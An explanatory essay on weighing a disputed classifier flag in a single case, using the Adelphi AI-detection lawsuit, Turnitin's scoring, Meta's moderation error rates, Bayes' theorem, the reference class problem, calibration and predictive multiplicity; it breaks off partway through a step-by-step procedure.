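# Disputed classifier decisions: judging uncertainty in a single case and setting human review by severity

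## A disputed flag and what the classifier's error rate shows

A classifier assigns cases to categories. It might label an email as spam, an essay as written by AI, or a social media post as breaking the rules. A flag is an output that puts a case in a category that can bring a penalty. Developers describe a classifier by how often it errs over thousands or millions of cases, but that error rate alone does not settle a dispute about one case, which usually concerns one person.

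One such dispute reached a New York court, and Justice Marber (2026) sets out the facts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University and took part in its support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he handed in an essay for a course on world civilisation. A tutor from the programme had helped him with it. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI. The report's main evidence was a score of 100% from Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for copying and, since 2023, for AI writing. Newby denied the charge in writing. He pointed to results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. His parents had run the essay through both, and he said each put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

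On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer told Newby he was responsible for a violation. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be blocked from registering for classes. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. Newby appealed, and the same officer refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning good enough.

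Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In her view, the professor's email undermined the accusation underlying the whole case. The university had given Newby no chance to bring an adviser of his choice, though its code of conduct promises one, and the officer had not considered the two contrary detector results. She also held that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a meaningful appeal. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, and Marber stayed within that limit. The court made no finding about who wrote the essay, although the CBS News article *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that it had found that Newby did not use AI.

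### What the 100% measured

According to Turnitin's guide for users, the percentage it reports is the share of a document's sentences that the software labels as AI-written, leaving out lists, headings, references and anything else that is not ordinary prose. *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish retelling by Dagens PS of an interview with Newby, misreports the score at the centre of the case as a 100 per cent probability that AI generated the essay.

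In a white paper, Turnitin (2024) described how the version it launched in December 2023 assigned those labels. The software slides a window of a few hundred words across the document, one sentence at a time. For each window, a model trained on human and AI writing returns a number between 0 and 1. A sentence's score is a weighted average over all the windows that contain it. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the company, the software labels the sentence as AI. If more than 20% of the sentences exceed the threshold, it flags the whole document as AI-generated.

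A 100% score means that every sentence the software counted was above the threshold. It doesn't show how far above the threshold they were, or how often essays students wrote themselves get the same score. In a document of a few hundred words, the windows have little room to overlap, and Turnitin warns that results are then mostly "all or nothing", so a text only partly written by AI can score 100%.

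In other products, the percentage means something else. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on AI detectors, says it could be a rank within a reference collection, a measure of similarity, or a raw model score rescaled to resemble a probability. A true probability of 100% would require that no human could have written the text, and hardly anyone would defend that claim about ordinary student prose.

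### From an error rate to the reliability of a flag

Counting cases shows how reliable a flag is. In this example, a detector checks 10,000 essays and flags 90% of the AI-written ones and 1% of the human-written ones. These figures are invented but realistic. The table shows the results if AI wrote 10% of the essays and if it wrote 1%.

| | AI wrote 10% | AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, flagged | 900 | 90 |
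| AI-written, not flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Human-written, flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Human-written, not flagged | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Reliability of a flag | 91% | 48% |

The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the category, here 10% or 1%. Sensitivity, which Turnitin calls recall, is the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags, 900 of 1,000 in the first pool. The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags, 90 of 9,000. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 essays that the detector classifies correctly. The reliability of a flag is the share of flagged essays that AI wrote, 900 of 990. Statisticians call this positive predictive value, and engineers call it precision.

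The detector is the same in both columns, but when AI-written essays become rarer, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 91% to 48%. Its accuracy rises because it classifies 99% of human essays correctly but only 90% of AI essays, so a pool with more human essays raises the average. In the 1% pool, a program that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99%. Turnitin's white paper uses almost the same example to explain why the company does not report accuracy.

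The general rule takes two lines. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged case belongs to the category as the probability of a flag for such a case, times the base rate, divided by the overall probability of a flag. The overall probability has two parts, correct flags (bs) and wrong flags ((1 − b)f), so the reliability R of a flag is

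R = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

If 10% of cases should be flagged (b = 0.1), and the classifier flags 90% of those (s = 0.9) and 1% of the rest (f = 0.01), the probability that a flag is correct is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or 91%. If only 1% of cases should be flagged (b = 0.01), the probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%.

Dividing the probability of a correct flag by the probability of a wrong one gives the same rule in the form of odds, which is often handier:

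R / (1 − R) = b / (1 − b) × s / f.

The left side is the odds after the flag, and b / (1 − b) is the odds before it. The flag's only effect is to multiply the earlier odds by s / f, which is 90 for this detector. In the 10% pool, the odds of AI authorship start at 1 to 9 and a flag raises them to 10 to 1. In the 1% pool, they start at 1 to 99 and end at 10 to 11. The flag is strong evidence in both pools, but in the 1% pool it does not make AI authorship more likely than not. Schnell does the same calculation for a cruder detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its flags are right 16% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time when AI wrote half of them.

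The odds form can also include other evidence, which a real dispute nearly always contains, such as Newby's two 0% results. Suppose a second detector clears 99% of human essays and misses 20% of AI-written ones (again invented figures). A clear result from it multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.99, about a fifth. Odds of 10 to 1 after the first detector's flag would fall to about 2 to 1, or a 67% probability that the essay was AI-written. This holds only if the two detectors err independently, and detectors that rely on similar features of a text may well not. Still, Adelphi's officer left out evidence that could have lowered the odds by that much.

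### Why "under 1%" does not mean "99% likely guilty"

Turnitin states that it keeps its false positive rate under 1%, meaning that it flags fewer than one in every hundred essays written by humans. Someone judging a dispute needs a different figure, the share of flagged essays that were written by humans. It is easy to confuse the two and conclude that "there is a 99% chance that the student did it", an error known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the 1% pool above, the detector flags exactly 1% of human essays, and 52% of its flags are wrong.

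A flag from that detector is right 99% of the time in a pool where AI wrote about 52% of the essays. The odds that an essay is AI-written have to start at 1.1 to 1, because the flag multiplies them by 90 and they have to reach 99 to 1.

The share of writing done by AI varies widely by place and year. Kuykendall (2023), in *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*, reported that Turnitin flagged 3.3% of 65 million papers as mostly AI-written in its detector's first months. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, though the programme forbade it. Each applicant wrote five essays, so the base rate per essay was lower. In the previous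 two rounds, applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.3 AI-written essays. If that held in 2025, AI wrote about a quarter of all the essays. At that base rate, 97% of flags from the detector in the table would be correct.

These are counts of flags, not base rates, because they include wrong flags and leave out AI-written texts that the detector missed. They can still be used to limit the share of flags that are wrong, without needing the base rate. Wrong flags as a share of all cases cannot exceed the false positive rate, so dividing that rate by the share of cases flagged gives the maximum share of flags that are wrong. With 3.3% of papers flagged and a false positive rate of 1%, at most 30% of the flags were wrong. The true share is probably lower, because "mostly AI-written" is a stricter test than Turnitin's usual 20% and fewer human papers would meet it. At the same false positive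 rate, at most 5% of flags would be wrong at a university where the detector flags 20% of papers, but all of them could be wrong where it flags only 1%.

A dean can do this calculation with the university's records and the vendor's false positive rate. The calculation assumes that the vendor's rate holds for that university's students, which may be wrong because error rates differ between groups of writers.

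### What to ask the vendor

The vendor cannot supply the base rate, because it depends on the pool of cases, not on the software. The vendor can supply the other figures, and the person judging a dispute should get them as counts, with the number of texts tested, the kind of text, and the number the detector flagged.

Asking for counts helps avoid a mix-up of terms that even vendors make. In a June 2023 post, Turnitin gave its sentence-level false positive rate as about 4% and explained this as the likelihood that a sentence highlighted as AI-written was in fact written by a human. That describes the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate. The white paper gives a sentence-level false positive rate of 0.42% for the company's first model, in service in 2023, measured on human-written papers. The first figure is about ten times the second, but it is a share of highlighted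 sentences rather than of human-written ones, and the texts probably differed too.

Turnitin says its false positive rate stays under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". The 20% refers to the software's score, so a human-written paper counts as a false positive only if it scores 20% or more. Below that, false positives are more common, and the software shows an asterisk instead of a number. An instructor who treats the asterisk as a sign of guilt therefore can't rely on the 1% figure. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer writers but misses more AI text. Turnitin has chosen to miss some, and says that a document it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

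For the white paper, Turnitin ran its second model on 719,877 student papers from before 2019, which suited the test because students had no chatbots to write with then. The model flagged 0.51% of them, or some 3,700 human-written papers. Sensitivity was 91% on a set of 2,970 documents that AI had written in whole or in part, but 77% on text from GPT-4, a stronger language model than the one whose writing the detector had mainly learned from. Under the formula, a false positive rate of 0.51% and a sensitivity of 91% make a flag right 95% of the time at a base rate of 10%, and 64% of the time at a base rate of 1%. With the GPT-4 sensitivity, the results are 94% and 60%. The false positive rate matters much more to someone facing a flag than this drop in sensitivity. At the advertised ceiling of 1%, with sensitivity still at 91%, the 64% would fall to 48%.

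Low sensitivity matters a good deal to someone who relies on a clean result, as Newby did, because a 0% score from a detector that misses much of the AI writing in circulation is weak evidence of innocence. Detectors also go out of date. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained a separate detector on essays from each of seven OpenAI models and tested each detector on essays from all seven. Every detector performed well on essays from the model used to train it. Most of those trained on older models also performed well on essays from the other older models, but poorly on essays by GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all seven models worked on essays from each of them.

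Which version of the software scored the text matters for the same reason. Turnitin updated its English-language model in February 2026 and changed the model's design in October. When Turnitin updated its Spanish model in May, its *AI writing detection model* release notes said that existing reports would keep their old scores unless someone resubmitted the work. By the time a dispute reaches a hearing, the error rate on the vendor's website may be for a different model from the one that scored the essay.

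A university with an archive can also measure the false positive rate for its own assignments by running the classifier on work its students submitted before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero on applications from the three admission rounds before ChatGPT could have played much part, and it flagged virtually none of them. This check does not cover students who write differently now, and it does not measure sensitivity.

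### Meta's 13 per cent

The same arithmetic applies at a much larger scale to Meta, which has published two very different rates for the same mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted and about one in ten of the posts Meta removed. Both figures can be correct because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. Only the one-in-ten rate is relevant to a user whose post has just been removed. By mid-2026, the reliability of removals averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

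Such averages can hide short periods when errors were much more common. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" late in 2025. A user who disputed a removal from that period was much more likely to be right than the average suggests.

The figures for removals do not cover bans on whole accounts. According to the same Meta report, the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions, was to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years (Meta, 2026). Many users were already complaining about bans, and more than 60,000 people signed a petition for human review of appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises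 a New York Times report on some of these complaints. In March, Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud and deception. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her that she could not request another review.

Meta's spokesman replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the 13% comes from tests Meta has run since March in which language models and people enforced its content policies.

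If the tests were sound, the 13% reduction in mistakes is a reason to prefer the new tools to the staff they replace, on average and for the kinds of decision tested. But it doesn't show how often the tools make mistakes. If staff made 1 mistake in 100, the tools would make 0.87, and if staff made 40 in 100, the tools would make about 35. It is also unclear what total the mistakes are measured against, or whether they include missed violations.

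Suppose that staff impose 1,000 penalties on some set of cases, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. On a reading favourable to Meta, the new tools would make 13% fewer wrongful penalties on the same cases and catch 10% more violations, giving 87 wrong penalties and 990 right ones. The share of penalties that are right improves from 90% to 92%, but about one penalised user in twelve is still innocent.

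The average also covers very different tasks. Meta claimed a drop of more than 60% in mistakes on adult sexual solicitation, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. If the overall drop is 13%, other kinds of violation, taken together, must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse. Meta employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) said that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a person disputing a ban would need error rates broken down by language and type of violation.

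The 13% figure does not apply to the five accounts in the newspaper's report, because the new tools did not ban them. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the report, gives the results of Meta's own check of each account: two bans were mistakes, one was justified, and hackers had taken over the other two accounts and broken the child safety rules. Hanson's ban was one of the mistakes, and Meta restored her accounts. Two mistakes in five is not an error rate, because reporters picked the accounts from among people who had complained. The rate that would have helped Hanson is the share of the older tools' fraud bans that turn out to be wrong when someone examines them, but Meta's published reliability figures don't include it because they cover removed content.

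## Choosing the group whose error rate applies to the case

Hanson's ban belongs to several groups of cases: bans for fraud, bans by Meta's older tools, bans on accounts with large followings, and bans on English teachers in Portugal. Each group may have a different share of wrong bans, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which group to use. The group whose frequency is used as the probability for a single member is called the reference class, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

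### One person in many groups

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. He observed that every individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it", so it might belong to an indefinite number of classes (quoted in Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*). Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, a rule that still has wide appeal.

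The two halves of that rule conflict. Newby was a first-year student, he was in a support programme for autistic people, and a tutor had helped with his essay on world civilisation. Each added description makes the group more like his case but leaves fewer essays in it, until it contains only his.

A narrowly defined group may have too few essays to show that a detector's error rate is low. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of a group's human-written essays, the chance that it flags none of n such essays is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a false positive rate of 10% and 30 essays, that chance is 4%, so 30 essays with no flags are only just enough to rule out a rate of 10%. Ruling out 1% with the same confidence takes about 300. A university might find 300 old essays by students writing in a second language, but it is unlikely to find that many by autistic first-years on world history.

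Choosing the narrowest group also doesn't settle the matter when groups overlap but neither contains the other. In December 1991, officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence pointed to at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total for all eight. Analysts estimated the missing amounts from what 117 other Nigerian smugglers had carried through the same airport in the same period. Commentators have since asked why they didn't use all smugglers at that airport, all Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or even toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one. The choice of group changes the estimated total, and the data don't determine which group to use.

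Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that some version of the problem arises in every major interpretation of probability, and he thought a general rule for solving it was unlikely. He preferred to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that a probability always comes with the description of the case on which it depends. This is a good habit for a hearing, where "a 91% chance" is incomplete without a condition such as "for an essay from this pool".

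### Splitting the essay pool

In the earlier pool of 10,000 essays, AI wrote 10% and 91% of the detector's flags were right. Suppose 500 of the writers, with one essay each, belong to a group whose style the detector handles badly. AI wrote 10% of their essays too, and the detector catches 90% of those, but it also flags 10% of the essays they wrote themselves.

| | Group of 500 | Other 9,500 | All 10,000 |
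|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, flagged | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| AI-written, not flagged | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Human-written, flagged | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Human-written, not flagged | 405 | 8,505 | 8,910 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Reliability of a flag | 50% | 95% | 91% |

The last column has not changed. A vendor who tests the detector on the whole pool will truthfully report a false positive rate of 1%. A dean who relies on that rate will put the chance of AI authorship at 91% for a flagged student in this group, when it is only 50%. The group writes 5% of the essays but receives half of the wrong flags. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 9 for these writers and by 171 for everyone else.

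### How far detector errors differ between writers

The best-known evidence of such a group is now dated. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

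Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are under a language model. Machine text tends to be predictable, as does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%, even though AI had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. These results are stronger evidence for this explanation than the original gap because they come from comparing the same essays before and after the changes.

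A false positive rate of 61.3% makes a flag almost worthless. Even if the detector caught every AI-written essay, a flag would multiply the odds of AI writing by only 1.6, so a base rate of 10% would become a probability of 15%. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 essays, but would have unanimously flagged only about 3 if they had erred independently at their average rate. The excess suggests that they shared a weakness, so an accuser who collects flags from several detectors may be counting the same mistake several times.

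These results don't give the error rate of a product on sale in 2026. The samples were small, most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an early language model, and the two sets of writers differed in age and task as well as in native language. Later results are mixed. Alongside the TOEFL study, Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and found no sign that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), however, cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by learners of English were labelled machine-written more often across sixteen systems. Both findings can be true because an error rate depends on both the detector and the population of texts.

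Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided differences between writers by comparing two versions of each document, the original and a professional editor's revision. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions of 135,389 documents by non-native speakers. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On originals from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Part of that spread comes from rescaling the scores and applying one threshold of 0.5 to every detector. The 13 did not include commercial products.

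The effect of editing is more useful to someone judging a dispute. Editing lowered the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study included no native writers, so it cannot confirm or correct the gap from 2023. But it shows that "non-native writer" is too coarse a group. When an editor revises the text, the same person making the same argument moves into a group with a different error rate, and whether that rate is higher or lower depends on the detector.

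The error rates for some groups have hardly been measured. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the existing evidence that detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI as anecdotal. Newby's lawyers could have named autistic writers as the relevant group, but they would have struggled to find an error rate for them.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot remove these errors. The argument uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of text assign to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set. If a text from AI falls into it with probability s and a text from some group of writers with probability f, then s − f cannot exceed the distance D between the two sources, and so

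f ≥ s − D.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a distance D of 0.85, the detector must flag at least 5% of what the group writes. The inequality is sound, but how much it limits the detector depends on D, which someone has to measure. GPTZero flagged almost none of the old applications that Isley and colleagues gave it. If it also catches most AI text of that kind, D was close to 1 for those applicants and the bound hardly restricts the detector. D could be much smaller for short texts or for writers with a plain style.

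### What a calibrated score leaves open

A vendor might reply that its scores are true probabilities. The property it would be claiming is calibration: among cases that receive probability p, a share p belong to the category. Write s(X) for the score of case X, and let Y = 1 if the case belongs to the category. The scores are calibrated if, for every value r that the classifier gives,

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r.

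This is an average over everyone with the same score. Suppose the detector in the table printed 90.9% beside each flagged essay and 1.1% beside each of the rest. It would be perfectly calibrated, since AI wrote 900 of the 990 flagged essays and 100 of the other 9,010. But the correct figure is 50% for flagged essays from the group of 500 and 95% for flagged essays from everyone else, so 90.9% is far too high for the smaller group and slightly too low for the larger one. These errors cancel in the average because the larger group has ten times as many flagged essays.

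A detector that printed 10% beside every essay in the pool would be calibrated, even though it could not distinguish one essay from another. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, add that two calibrated forecasts can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. The forecasts don't contradict each other because they average over different sets of days.

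The natural fix is to require calibration within each group that matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that a score is then equally strong evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, rejects this with an example about risk scores. Eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex, all include people with a score of 8, meaning an 80% probability of the predicted outcome. The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, since 92.5% of the men with an 8 have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women.

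One of the women is Emily, who is white and 20. Her chance is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a white woman of 20. Hu's figures imply 65% for white women of all ages, so Emily's chance falls from 80% to 65% when sex is added to race, then rises to 70% when age is added. Narrowing the group doesn't move the estimate steadily toward one answer, and someone who stops at a convenient point can get a different result from someone who adds one more detail.

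Calibrating within every possible group does not solve the problem either, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in all of them. If a classifier makes any mistakes, the cases it got wrong form a group in which its scores are not calibrated. This limit is less serious than it looks, because nobody can pick out that group without already knowing the answers. The groups that matter in a dispute are ones that people can identify beforehand.

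Defenders of calibration can make the weaker claim that scores mean the same for groups on average, whatever they mean for individuals. Hu replies that a classifier scores people, not groups, and that the average is little comfort to the person with the score. She adds that to know calibration by race fixes the meaning of Emily's score, one must already know that race is the right group for her. Someone with a general method for finding the right group, she argues, could look up its rate directly and would not need the assurance of calibration. Her argument still allows calibration to be useful in practice, since a score that fails the calibration test for second-language writers is a bad guide to their cases, even if passing the test would not have settled any of them.

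Multicalibration takes the idea as far as data allow. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r, X in g) = r

for every group g in the collection and every score r. In practice the developer tolerates small deviations and leaves out groups too small to measure. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe how to get there. Look for a group in which the average score differs from the observed share, correct the scores there, and repeat. Each correction reduces the total squared error of the scores, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends. In the essay example, changing 90.9% to 50% for the group's 90 flagged essays and to 95% for the other 900 reduces the squared error on flagged essays from about 82 to 65.

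The corrected score of 50% is better for someone from the group of 500 because it no longer overstates the case against them. But 90 people still receive that score, and it does not distinguish the 45 who wrote their own essays from the 45 who didn't. It may also be wrong for a smaller group that nobody put on the list. Two multicalibrated classifiers can also give the same person different scores. Similarly, Stern discusses two well-calibrated models of death in intensive care that differed by more than 20 percentage points for a fifth of 11,320 patients.

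### Whether the problem can go away

Some philosophers of machine learning think that, in favourable conditions, deep neural networks can overcome the problem of choosing a reference class. A traditional statistical model with many features tends to fit the quirks of its data and predict new cases badly, so its builder has to choose a few features and accept a broad reference class. Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, apparently because training favours simple solutions that give irrelevant features little weight. In effect, the network finds a narrow group of relevantly similar cases by itself.

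Supporters of this view limit it to settings with plenty of data and a reliable network. AI detection shows why these limits matter. Three of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested were classifiers trained on labelled human and AI text. At the common threshold, their false positive rates on the same manuscripts were 17%, 88% and 93%. Whatever groupings these classifiers had learned, at least two of them worked very badly for non-native researchers. A person judging a flag still has to ask the original question of how often the network errs on texts like the disputed one.

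Roth and Tolbert accept that no finite amount of data singles out the right group for a single prediction, but they are more optimistic about large numbers of predictions. If two models often disagree by a wide margin, the cases on which they disagree form a group, and checking the outcomes there will show at least one model to be wrong. Someone can then correct it, so widespread disagreement between equally well-supported models cannot last. This argument helps Meta, which has millions of cases, provided it can establish the truth in enough of them. It is much less useful to a university that hears forty disputes a year, and by its own terms it does not settle any one of them.

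In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) denies that there is a real problem. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects some facts about a case and turns them into a number, and that the case has no true probability against which to check that number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen argues that she was right to treat the figure as her own risk, so long as she understood that another method could have given another number. The sensible way to choose a method is to decide for which set of cases the predicted probabilities should add up to the number of outcomes that actually occur.

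That removes the metaphysical puzzle, but someone still has to choose the group over which predictions should add up. An integrity office wants them to add up over all the flags it handles, while a student who writes in a second language wants them to add up over writers like her. The essay table shows that a method can do the first without doing the second. Devanesan (2023) makes a related point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objecting that doctors who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as one proposal recommends, still have to decide which objective considerations should count. Höltgen also concedes that a handful of grave decisions is too few to expect calibration, and suggests more caution with them than with routine cases. Expulsions and permanent bans are grave decisions for the people who face them.

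### Choosing and defending a group

No formula determines the group, so a reviewer needs a procedure that others can check. The procedure below combines Reichenbach's rule with the evidence on detectors.

1. Fix what counts as a flag, and use error rates for exactly that output from the same version of the classifier. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI use and also accepted lower confidence, its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.
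2. List the candidate groups before anyone looks up their rates, and let the accused person add to the list. Include facts about the text, such as its length, genre and editing, as well as facts about the writer. Leave out a group if nobody can explain how membership would affect the classifier's output.
3. For each group, get the number of known innocent cases tested and the number flagged. Work out what range of rates the counts allow.
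4. Prefer the narrowest group whose range is tight enough to be useful. A narrower group earns its place only if its rate differs from that of the wider one.
5. Keep the base rate separate from the false positive rate. A group's false positive rate describes how the classifier treats its writing, while a group's base rate describes what other members did, and a reviewer who uses it should say so openly.
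6. Calculate the reliability of the flag for every group that survives, and record them all with the reason for preferring one. Use the same grouping for the next similar case.

Suppose a student who writes in English as a second language disputes a flag on a chemistry lab report. The university has run the detector on work written before ChatGPT was released. The counts below are invented, and the calculation assumes a base rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 90% throughout.

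| Group | Human texts tested | Flagged | False positive rate | Reliability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 91% |
| Second-language writers | 300 | 12 | 4% | 71% |
| Lab reports | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Lab reports by second-language writers | 20 | 0 | 0% to 14% | 42% to 100% |

The last group fits the student best, but its false positive rate is almost unknown, because 20 reports with no false positives are compatible with any rate up to about 14%. The two groups above it have usable data, but their rates differ. The university could argue that native language hardly matters in lab reports because they follow a fixed form, while the student could argue that this form makes her prose even more predictable. Either might be right, and we can't tell which from the counts.

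A reviewer in this position should record both figures and work with 71% until the university tests more lab reports by second-language writers. The university, unlike the student, can supply the missing evidence, because it chose the detector and holds the archive. If the finding against her would stand at 95% but fall at 71%, the written decision should state that the result depends on the choice of group.

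## Checking whether equally accurate classifiers agree on the case

The student who disputes the flag on her lab report has another reason to doubt it. Whichever group the reviewer picks, the calculation is based on this one detector. The company that built it could have ended up with a different detector that was just as accurate overall but cleared her report. Training starts from random settings and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A different seed, or a slightly different sample of training texts, produces a different model.

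In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on random samples from COMPAS, a dataset that researchers often use to study the prediction of reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person in the test data would reoffend. For another person the models split about evenly, so the prediction would have depended on which model was used. Looking at a single model's predictions would not have revealed this difference between the two people.

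### Measuring disagreement

The standard definitions come from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Call the classifier in use h₀, and write R(h) for the share of cases that a classifier h gets wrong. Choose an error tolerance ε, such as 1 percentage point. The set of near-equally accurate models contains every model h of the chosen type for which

R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

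Researchers call this set of about equally accurate classifiers the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Predictive multiplicity exists when some model in the set classifies at least one case differently from the baseline classifier h₀.

Marx and colleagues measure its extent in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set gives a different answer from h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer replaced h₀ with another model from the set. In their example there are 100 cases, 25 of each of four types, and four classifiers. Each classifier gets a different type wrong and the other three right, so all four are 75% accurate. Replacing h₀ with any of the other three changes 50 answers, so discrepancy is 50%. For every case, at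 least one of the other three gives a different answer from h₀, so ambiguity is 100%.

The values can also be large on real data. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 1%, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to scores, counting a case only if its score can change by at least a chosen amount. It also describes ambiguity as the share of cases an institution would have to hold back if it refused to decide automatically whenever a competing model disagreed.

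Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole pool of cases. For one case, Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency, the probability that two different models drawn at random give it the same answer. Suppose that, of *n* models, *a* flag the case and *b* clear it. Then 2*ab* of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of models disagree, so

self-consistency = 1 − 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If 8 of 10 models flag the student's report and 2 clear it, 32 of the 90 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 0.64. The scale is easy to misread because it doesn't go down to zero. For ten models, it runs from 0.44 when they split five to five to 1 when they all agree.

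Self-consistency is also the same whether 8 of the 10 models flag the report or 8 clear it. A measure that Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, calls obscurity distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of the other models that disagree with a reference model, such as the one in use. If 7 other models flag the student along with the detector in use, 2 of the other 9 disagree with it, or 22%. If only 1 other model flags her, 8 of the other 9 disagree, or 89%.

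An 8 to 2 split among the ten models measures how much the answer depends on chance differences in training. It does not mean there is an 80% chance that AI wrote the report, and none of the other numbers here gives that probability either. Even if all ten models agreed, they could all be wrong.

### Running the test on one case

A developer, or anyone else with the training data and code, can find the split in five steps.

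1. Fix the tolerance, the threshold and the number of models before running any of them on the disputed case.
2. Draw a new training set of the same size at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and train a model on it with a new seed. Do this many times. Keep the disputed case out of the training data.
3. Measure each model's errors on labelled cases that none of the models trained on, and discard the models that fall outside the tolerance.
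4. Run the remaining models on the disputed case. Record how many flag it, how many clear it, and each model's score.
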